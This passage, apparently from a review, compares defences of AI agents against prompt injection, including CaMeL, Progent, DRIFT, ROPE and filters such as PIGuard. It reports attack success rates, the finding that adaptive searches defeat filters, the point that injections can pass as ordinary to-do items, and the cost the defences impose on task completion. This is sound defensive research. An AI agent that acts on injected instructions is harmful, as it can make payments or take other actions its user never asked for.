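*AutoDojo* tested four defences of this broad kind, and CaMeL gave the best protection overall. Progent and DRIFT derive limits on the agent's tools from the user's request, while ROPE also checks whether sensitive details, such as a payee's account, can be traced back to the user. Four researchers worked on both AutoDojo and ROPE, so an independent test would be useful. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard.

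The difference was greatest when users left decisions to the agent. Some requests specify the action, such as changing an address to one the user provides, while others leave it open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the specific requests and 54.2% of the open ones. An attacker can write an injection as an ordinary to-do item, so a filter for suspicious instructions has little to detect. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate never exceeded 11% for either kind of request.

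These restrictions make agents less useful. When nobody attacked, CaMeL reduced performance the most on four of the five models tested, and DRIFT cut the share of tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE reduced performance by at most seven percentage points. For an open-ended request, Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read information. This stops an injected payment, but presumably also stops a genuine one that the user had listed.

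Filters are another layer outside the model, and can screen both an agent's inputs and its outputs. They are easy to add and stop careless attackers, but they can also keep the agent from completing legitimate tasks. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74.2% to 39.2%, and an adaptive search still succeeded 71% of the time. With Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google, the model completed 58.8% of tasks, but 90% of attacks succeeded. Adding more filters did not stop the attacks either.

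Agents that plan their steps before reading untrusted data have not faced an equally demanding test. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because such planning would block the attacks in most of their scenarios. AutoDojo did test such defences, but its attacker was not told which one it faced and had only six rounds. An attacker who knew a defence's rules could look for mistakes in them, or target any part of the system that still relies on a model's judgement. DRIFT, for example, uses a language model to decide whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Against DRIFT, AutoDojo's success rate was more than double the fixed attack's on all three models for which it reports figures, but reached at most 9.0%.

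Dhouib and colleagues recommend using RAISED alongside access controls, isolated environments and tools with few permissions. A trained model can help when the agent must be free to make a choice within those limits, such as picking a hotel from its reviews, while a spending cap limits the loss if the model is fooled. It is hard to decide how much to rely on each because current benchmarks do not compare them fairly. He and colleagues point out that in some tasks a fixed plan makes the injection irrelevant, while in others it withholds information that the agent needs. A fair test would use tasks that the agent can complete only by acting on text that an attacker may have written.
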